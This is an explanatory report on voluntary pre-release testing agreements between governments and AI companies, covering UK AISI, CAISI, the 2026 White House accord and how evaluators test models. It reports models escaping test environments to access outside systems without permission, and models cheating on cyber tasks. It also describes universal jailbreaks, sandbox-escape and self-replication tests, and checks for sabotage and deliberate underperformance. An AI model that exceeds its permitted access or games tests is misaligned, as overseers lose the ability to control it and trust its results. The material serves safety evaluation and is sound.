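# Voluntary agreements between governments and AI companies to test models before release

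## What voluntary testing agreements are and how they began

Under a voluntary testing agreement, an AI company lets a government examine a new model, usually before its public release. Government scientists measure what the model can do, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also try to get past the company's safeguards. The law does not require companies to take part in most of this testing. The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Commerce Department. Both go back to 2023, when the British and American governments began asking the leading companies for promises about future models.

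### Why governments want to see models early

A company knows far more than any government about a model it has not released. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said at a summit in November 2023 that until that week, the only people testing the safety of new models were the companies developing them (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the British institute, acknowledged that a few private organisations also evaluated the most advanced systems. But most evaluations took place inside the top companies, and neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. The companies also had no common standard of quality.

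Governments also contribute expertise to the testing. To find out whether a model gives real help to a weapons programme, a tester has to know what real help would look like, and much of that knowledge is secret. The UK government gave this as its reason for thinking that only governments can run national security evaluations. A thorough test therefore needs both the company's model and the government's expertise.

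Testing before release matters because some releases are permanent. If a model is closed, meaning that the company keeps it on its own servers, the company can still tighten the filters, cut off a user or withdraw the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can then copy the model, train it further, run it on their own machines and pass it on. The developer can neither see nor stop any of this, so it cannot recall the model if someone discovers a danger a week later. Developers can repair closed models after deployment, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, notes that such repairs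 disrupt the businesses that have come to depend on a model.

Competition gives AI companies a reason to test less, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A voluntary agreement is one way to get some of the evidence in the meantime, and it can be reached quickly. The White House called in the heads of four AI companies in May 2023 and had written commitments from seven companies by 21 July.

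### Frontier models, evaluations and safeguards

These agreements mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The frontier moves whenever a better model appears, and an agreement's exact wording determines which models it covers. The White House commitments of July 2023 applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Read literally, this excluded a new model that only equalled GPT-4. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the White House changed the test in September to compare a new model with the same company's previous best, which brought in developers well behind the leaders. A later set of promises, made in Seoul, covered any general-purpose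 model that could "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities and safeguards before its release to the public. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Abilities and safeguards need separate tests because a model may know enough chemistry to be dangerous but refuse to share it. The risk then depends on how hard it is to get past the refusal. Testers often assess this by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers.

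In 2023 the British institute expected to begin with four areas:

- abilities that a malicious user could exploit, such as help with cybercrime or with biology and chemistry
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and loss of privacy
- the strength of the safeguards
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving the people in charge of a system or making copies of itself

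The UK government acknowledged that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do, and it ruled out certifying any system as "safe".

A voluntary agreement here means a company's promise to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. A binding rule is a duty imposed by law or regulation and backed by a penalty or a state power to stop a release. Companies that make voluntary promises are still subject to ordinary law, and someone harmed by a model can sue. A company can also decline to renew or extend a voluntary agreement. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that the British institute might not get to test the two companies' latest systems.

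### Pledges, access agreements and safety frameworks

News reports often use "commitment" for three different things, and a government learns something different from each.

A public pledge is a statement of how a company intends to behave. The best-known example is the White House commitments of 2023. Companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information on managing risks with governments and one another. They did not promise to let government scientists test the systems. Under a pledge, officials learn mostly what the company decides to tell them. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises, and that only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting. The wording was also too loose to check directly, so the researchers had to break the commitments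 down into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score the companies.

An access agreement is a signed document between one company and one testing body that lets the government's own staff work with the model, so officials no longer have to rely on the company's account of its own tests. The American agreements of 2024 were access agreements, and FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* described them as going deeper than the earlier public commitments for this reason. Access still depends on which version of the model the company provides, how long before release, and with which safeguards switched on. It also gives the government no authority over the release. The British institute's founding paper disclaimed responsibility for release decisions, which stay with the company.

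A safety framework is a company's own published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A government can learn from a framework what thresholds a company has set and what it says it will do when a model reaches them, but not whether a particular model has crossed one, because the company runs the tests and judges the results. The company can also change the thresholds. Frameworks have still become more common, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

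The three overlap, which is probably why people confuse them. A company may pledge in public to write a safety framework, then cite a government's test results when it applies that framework to a new model. But of the three, only an access agreement gives officials a chance to find a dangerous ability before release if the company's own tests miss it.

### From the first promises to the end of 2025

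The earliest of these promises came in June 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). He linked the promise to a new expert taskforce with £100 million of funding.

The US government began with commitments about how companies would behave. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight such commitments at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains the text. Besides testing and information sharing, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, help outsiders find and report flaws, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.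 They also promised to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, study risks to society, and build AI that would help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September, bringing the total to 15: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a "bridge to government action", with an executive order in preparation and legislation to follow. The companies also described the arrangement as temporary, saying that they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

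Government testing became an international aim at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak spoke of a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release. The text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. Ten governments and the European Union, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI, "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and agreed that these should happen both before and after deployment. The statement did not commit any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date. China signed the summit's general declaration on the risks of AI but was not among the governments in the testing statement. By late April 2024, Politico was reporting that three of four major developers had not yet given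 the British institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The Bletchley summit's lasting result was two institutes. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day. The United States created an institute of the same name within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, following President Biden's AI executive order of that autumn.

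At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, which covered what they would do after a bad test result. The signatories included Zhipu.ai of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Samsung of South Korea. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain what the company would do on reaching one. In the extreme case, companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). This promise was much stronger than anything in the White House commitments, but the role for governments was weaker. Companies would take account of outside evaluations, and consult their home governments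 on thresholds, "as appropriate".

The first formal American access agreements followed on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which the US institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements were still "non-legally binding", as Jackson (2024) described them in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, but they named a testing body and specified when it would receive models, which the Bletchley statement had not done.

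Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. On 14 February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. Kyle said that its work would not change. But the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias, which the institute had originally planned to evaluate. The institute would now focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

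In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI. The tone of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* was hostile to regulation, and it gave the centre the extra job of guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign rules. Yet it kept the testing. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The 2024 memoranda survived too, although CAISI later renegotiated them, as MeriTalk reported in 2026. (By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).)

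Biden's executive order put mandatory requirements on developers, but the next administration rescinded it. The voluntary commitments of 2023, which were meant to serve until the government acted, were still in place at the end of 2025. By then, Congress had passed little legislation to follow them.

### What is in dispute

Supporters of voluntary agreements say they give governments knowledge they could not otherwise get, and that officials and companies can revise them as fast as the models change. Advocates of binding rules reply that a company under competitive pressure will drop a promise once keeping it becomes expensive, so only a duty backed by a penalty will work. Broader critics of the industry, borrowing Facebook's old motto "move fast and break things", say that companies release products first and leave the public to suffer the harm from their mistakes. Critics on the opposite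 side object that a review no company dares refuse is already a licence, but without the statute, published criteria and right of appeal of a proper licensing system.

Which of these views looks strongest depends a good deal on whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces, whether the tests reveal the risks that matter, and what laws can add that a voluntary agreement cannot.

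## What AI companies have now agreed to

By December 2026 the leading American AI companies had made promises about testing under several arrangements, each with a different set of companies. Five developers let CAISI examine their models. An executive order of June 2026 gave companies a second way to submit models to the US government, for models that are unusually good at hacking. UK AISI also has access, on older and looser terms. In September six companies signed an accord with President Trump that is mostly about how they will check themselves. No law requires a company to join any of these arrangements.

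### The CAISI agreements

CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not name those partners, but its previously announced agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, which makes five developers in total.

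Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before their public release and may continue studying them afterwards. Developers "frequently" supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide a model's capabilities. They may not always do so, and NIST did not explain who decides which version CAISI receives.

Evaluators from other parts of government may join the testing. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes and which brings together national security experts from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use what they know about real weapons programmes.

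By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that companies had handed over before release. NIST gave only the total, so it is hard to judge how thorough the tests were or whether any company changed a model because of them.

The aims of the testing have widened since 2024, when the American institute mainly planned to study risks and suggest safety improvements. NIST still lists "voluntary product improvements" as an aim, but it now also wants the government to understand "the state of international AI competition", which concerns trade and foreign policy as much as safety.

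NIST mentioned no penalty for breaking an agreement, no minimum number of days for the tests, and no duty to publish the results. The closest thing to a sanction is probably the loss of a useful relationship with CAISI, which the commerce secretary has made the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. NIST did say that the drafters made the agreements flexible to keep up with fast progress. That is sensible when nobody knows what next year's models will do, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a company has fallen short.

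### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and this one asks AI companies for nothing that they cannot refuse. It works in stages:

1. The government develops classified benchmarks, or standard tests, for advanced hacking ability.
2. Developers may assess their models against these benchmarks.
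3. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, can designate a sufficiently capable model as a covered frontier model.
4. The developer can then give the government access to the model up to 30 days before release.

This early access is partly for defence. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes it as access "for trusted partners to strengthen cybersecurity". The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can volunteer to find and fix software flaws on a large scale. A model that can find security holes for a criminal can also find them for a local utility or community bank, and a few weeks' head start gives defenders time to close some of them. Defenders therefore have to use the model during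 the same 30 days in which evaluators are trying to find out how dangerous it is.

The order is narrower than the CAISI agreements, which cover national security risks in general. The benchmarks, as the White House describes them, measure only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at biology would not qualify for early review under the order. Designation also seems to depend on developers' cooperation, because they "may" run the benchmarks, and the White House did not explain how officials would designate a model if its developer declined to run them.

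Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises "any mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite the order as its authority to make a company wait for approval, even if tests have gone badly. A company may release a covered frontier model on the first of the 30 days, or skip the review, without violating the order. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep the powers they already have under other laws.

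The order directed officials to work out a voluntary framework with AI developers, and one followed in August. The administration has not published it, and critics of unofficial licensing have attacked this secrecy. According to press reports, the framework covers only closed models, which companies submit close to launch.

If those reports are right, the framework leaves out open-weight models, for which early testing matters most because nobody can recall them once they are released. Submission close to launch is also much less useful than 30 days' notice, because by then the company has usually set a launch date and told its customers. Evaluators who find a serious problem in the last week can still warn the company, but a delay is harder for it than it would have been a month earlier, and there is less time to check whether a fix has worked.

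### British access

UK AISI's access to models goes back to the promise that three developers made to Britain in June 2023 and to the looser Bletchley statement. That access depends legally on the companies' consent, because UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, set the conditions of a test or delay a release. A company can lawfully refuse, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic could consider keeping their latest systems from the institute, as Kelly reported in September 2026.

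CAISI also depends on the companies' consent, but it is part of their home government, which buys their products and controls their exports. The companies therefore have reasons beyond testing to stay on good terms with that government. Britain has less to bargain with. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the British institute can mainly offer them the quality of its work. The two governments could share models or findings, but NIST did not mention Britain when it announced the new agreements in May 2026, although it had done so in its 2024 announcement.

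### The September accord

The most prominent of the recent promises does not give any government access to anything. On 29 September 2026, after a meeting at the White House, Trump signed a two-page document with the leaders of six companies. The signatories were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump posted the document on his social media site, Truth Social. It is known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the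 same day.

The industry seems to have written the agreement. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The accord came after a series of incidents in which models got into other people's computers during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own. A check just before release could have come too late to prevent such incidents. The accord deals with this better than the June order because its controls are supposed to operate during training as well as after release.

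It describes four layers of checks, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in some detail:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
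2. **An internal review team.** A team inside the company checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors. It has to make sure that the company fixes what they find.

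The second and fourth layers address the risk that managers who want to launch a model will ignore employees' concerns. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing. A review team with access to independent directors would give worried employees somewhere else to take their concerns. It might not have changed the outcome at OpenAI, since directors can also want to move quickly.

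The wording of the accord is looser than some of the coverage suggested. By Mascellino's account, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" put the four layers in place, whereas webindia123 wrote that the document "mandates" them. Elsewhere the signatories state more firmly that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. But the accord leaves largely undefined what they have promised to do. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the first item, which requires "robust" controls. The four layers do not include a test that a model has to pass or a level of danger at which a company must stop. In that respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, under which each company had to set such a level.

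The signatories left room for legislation, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ..." This doesn't commit any of the six to supporting a bill, but they would find it awkward to argue later that audits and board committees were unworkable.

The accord currently has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that outside inspection would be difficult because the models are so complex: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." This argument is odd, because the government's own testing centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations.

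A company that breaks the accord can still face legal action under other laws if someone is harmed. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach under a Californian computer fraud statute. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But plaintiffs in such cases sue over the damage, so they would have much the same claim against a company that had not signed the accord.

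### The first deadlines

The accord contained no dates. Trump said at the signing that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

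The Force then met the six companies and agreed a timetable with them, which the White House published on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company is to do. (SpaceX takes the place of xAI, which is now part of it.)

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
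- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, it is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

These dates make the accord easier to check. Before December, a company could truthfully say it was working on all four layers, but in January a journalist will be able to ask it who the auditor is.

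The timetable is much less strict about results. The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors also arrive a month before the companies adopt minimum standards. They could spend that month getting to know the company, but they could not yet judge whether it meets those standards. Because the standards are internal, each of the six companies may be audited against a different document. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and work out common standards and best practices, but they set no date. The board meeting is the weakest commitment, since a company only has to aim to hold it.

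### Audits and measurements

| | CAISI agreements | June order and August framework | UK AISI access | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic | Developers of covered frontier models that choose to take part | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023; others endorsed testing at Bletchley | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia |
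| **What the company provides** | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Early access to models, reportedly closed ones only | Access to models, on terms the company accepts | Its own controls, review team, auditor and board committee |
| **When** | Before and after release; no minimum period announced | Up to 30 days before release; reportedly close to launch | Usually before release; no fixed date | Auditor in place by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
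| **Who sees the results** | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | The US government and "trusted partners" | UK AISI | The company and its board committee |
| **What becomes public** | No duty to publish announced | Framework itself unpublished | Some results, case by case | Deadlines; no reported duty to publish audits |
| **If the company backs out** | No penalty announced | No penalty; the order authorises no licensing | No penalty | No enforcement mechanism; "morally binding" |

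The accord and the CAISI agreements both provide for outside scrutiny, but one is not a substitute for the other. Under the accord, the company chooses and hires an auditor to check whether its controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides what they are intended to do. CAISI's evaluators work for the government, and they can choose their own questions and measure for themselves what the model can do.

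Suppose a company decides its filters should block 95 per cent of requests for help with a certain toxin. An auditor checks the logs, repeats some of the trials and confirms that the filters meet this target, so the company passes the audit. A government chemist might read the answers that got through and see that one of them supplies the step amateurs usually get wrong. The auditor did its job properly, but it had no reason to ask whether 95 per cent was enough, and may not have had the knowledge to answer.

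Audits can find problems that government tests miss. CAISI sees only the models and versions that a company sends it. An auditor with proper access could read incident reports and interview staff, and might learn that the company turns a filter off for large customers or that nobody has checked the alerts for months. It could also examine how the company uses a model internally before government evaluators know the model exists. Several of the incidents that led to the accord began during this kind of internal use.

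Auditors report their findings to the board committee, and published accounts of the accord mention no duty to pass them to the government or the public. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but as things stand, that confidence would have to rest largely on the companies' descriptions of what their auditors found. CAISI need not publish its findings either, but government officials at least have them and can act on them if they have the authority and are willing to use it.

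Only Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have promised both to let CAISI test their models and to hire auditors. Microsoft lets CAISI test its models but has not signed the accord. Meta and Nvidia have promised to hire auditors, but neither was among the companies in CAISI's May announcement, so the US government may know less about their models than people would assume from the signing ceremony. Amazon joined the White House commitments in 2023 but is not listed under either agreement.

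## How a government tests a model before release

The voluntary agreements leave most of the details of testing to the company and the testers, but evaluations tend to go through the same stages. The company gives the testers access to a version of its model, and the testers choose which dangers to look for. They try to bring out the model's best performance, compare its scores with those of earlier models and human experts, and report the results. UK AISI publishes many of its findings, and companies summarise others in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models.

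### Access to the model

An evaluation begins when a company tells the testers that a model is nearly ready and gives them a way to use it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what testers need into model access, information about the model, and time.

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets them inspect all the calculations inside the model and train it further.

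Outside testers often get only black-box access, which makes it hard to tell whether a model that answers poorly lacks the knowledge or is refusing to help. Reading the model's chain of thought makes this easier to tell. Companies have some reason to be careful about giving deeper access, because a tester could use it to leak trade secrets or misuse an unguarded model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which file.

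The company can also tell testers how it trained the model, what its own tests found and which safeguards it plans to use. Without this information, testers may repeat work the company has already done. They often have little time, since outside evaluations before release range from less than a week to more than 20 working days.

The testers and the company also have to agree on which version of the model to test. To test what the model can do, they may use a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, or the ordinary model with its classifiers switched off. Classifiers are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. To measure how well the public product resists misuse, testers need the safeguards switched on, as they will be for users. News reports sometimes fail to distinguish between these two kinds of result. If a model hacks into a network with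 its safeguards off, a criminal with an ordinary account may still be unable to get it to do the same.

The model may also still be changing during testing. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested a "near-final" copy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Results from such a copy are useful only if the company makes no important changes afterwards.

### Choosing the dangers to test for

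Testers cannot try everything, so they usually start with a way someone could cause serious harm and work out which steps are hardest. A model that helps with an easy step adds little danger.

For biological and chemical weapons, for example, OpenAI asks what a model adds to what an attacker could already do, and it sets two levels of concern. A model is rated "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in producing a known pathogen, and "Critical" if it helps an expert create a new one. The two levels call for different tests because a novice needs patient troubleshooting of standard laboratory work, while an expert needs original ideas about design. For hacking, OpenAI's worst cases include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and the disruption of industrial control systems. Government testers can add scenarios based on secret intelligence.

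Loss of control is harder to plan for, because there may be no human attacker. UK AISI has built tests of the abilities that a model would need to escape supervision. RepliBench measures whether a model could copy itself to other computers, and SandboxEscapeBench tests whether it can break out of a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers run it. A model with these abilities will not necessarily use them, so testers examine its behaviour separately. UK AISI has also studied ways to catch a model that underperforms on purpose.

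### The main kinds of test

The quickest method is a set of questions. Testers put hundreds of them to the model and a program scores the answers, as UK AISI explained in 2024. This measures knowledge. It would be worrying if the model scored close to specialists on questions whose answers are hard to look up, such as why a particular laboratory procedure keeps failing. But a high score doesn't prove the model could guide someone through weeks of practical work. A low score is more reassuring, provided the testers have tried hard to get good answers.

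Testers can check directly whether a model can hack. They run it as an agent, meaning it can use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it had a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Many such tasks are simple to score because they hide a string of text, called a flag, that the agent should be able to reach only by breaking in.

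UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Long chains are a much harder test than single tasks. A model that got each step right 95 per cent of the time and could not retry would finish a 32-step attack in fewer than one in five runs. Agents can usually retry, so a range also measures how well a model recovers from mistakes. Testers worry most when a model completes the whole chain without help, especially on a well-defended network.

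Testers can run an uplift trial to measure how much a model helps a person, which question sets and agent tasks cannot show. This matters most for biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work. Testers give a group of novices a task and let some of them use the model, while the others have only ordinary resources such as a search engine. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. If the novices with the model regularly succeed at a dangerous step that the others fail, the model has removed a real obstacle. The tasks have to be safe substitutes for the dangerous ones. Trials also need volunteers, supervision and sometimes weeks in a laboratory, so they are hard to fit in shortly before a release.

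In a separate exercise, testers attack the model's safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or arranging requests so that a model gives help it should refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests without being redesigned for each. UK AISI found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried from OpenAI's list, and The Decoder reports that it took six hours to develop. The time matters because any large model probably has some jailbreaks, and good safeguards make them slow and expensive to find. But in February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that had generated universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

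Testers should also check whether the jailbroken model is still competent, since some jailbreaks make the answers worse. OpenAI's outside testers measure this loss when they rate how serious an attack is. Testers also have to count the harmless requests that the safeguards block, because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on dangerous requests but be useless to biologists. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent for Sol.

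In the remaining kind of test, testers check what a model tends to do when it has the chance to break the rules. They build a scenario, give the model an ordinary assignment and watch. In one of UK AISI's simulations, the model helps with safety research inside an imaginary AI company, and the testers look for sabotage. They found no sabotage by GPT-6 Astra. It would be worrying if a model repeatedly deceived people or exceeded its instructions when nobody had asked it to. Even a fairly low rate of such behavior can matter, because companies may run the same model millions of times.

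### Elicitation

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools, a poor prompt or too little time. Testers therefore try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. According to OpenAI's account of outside testing, UK AISI gave agents live internet access in one cyber test so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

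Test results depend heavily on how much computing a model is allowed to use. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need to let recent models read and write a great deal of text before their hacking ability becomes clear. UK AISI later found that raising the usual computing limits changed both the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve and how fast AI appeared to be improving. A test with a tight limit can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is.

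The number of attempts also matters. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 out of 10 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, an attacker who could try ten times would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a failed one might alert the defenders, but when it is easy to retry, the average score still understates what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve.

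Testers can also overestimate a model. UK AISI found that all five models it checked sometimes cheated on its cyber tasks by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent, or 67 of 475 runs, for GPT-5.4. If testers counted only captured flags, they could credit a model with a skill that it never used. They also need to read the records of the agent's actions, which can be enormous. UK AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, to help testers do this.

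### Comparing models over time

A raw score is hard to interpret, so testers compare it with what people can do. In one task, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to work out how a program operates without its source code. UK AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours, according to Digital Today. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours. These comparisons are rough, but officials can use them to judge how much expert work a criminal could get from the model instead of paying a person to do it.

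Testers also give successive models the same tasks. On UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, the average pass rates were 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4, 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview and 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. According to gentic.news, no model could solve tasks at that level before April 2025. The site gives Mythos Preview's score as 73 per cent, a figure from an earlier report. The small gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of which was better at hacking. The improvement since early 2025 is much too large to be explained by differences in scoring.

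In May 2026 UK AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. Length in such studies normally means the time a human expert would need. If it doubled every four months, for example, it would increase eightfold in a year, and a year-old evaluation would be a poor guide to current models.

Fast progress also makes the tests too easy. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which uses a small, weakly defended network. UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers did not know about. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)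 reported that both models had succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth.

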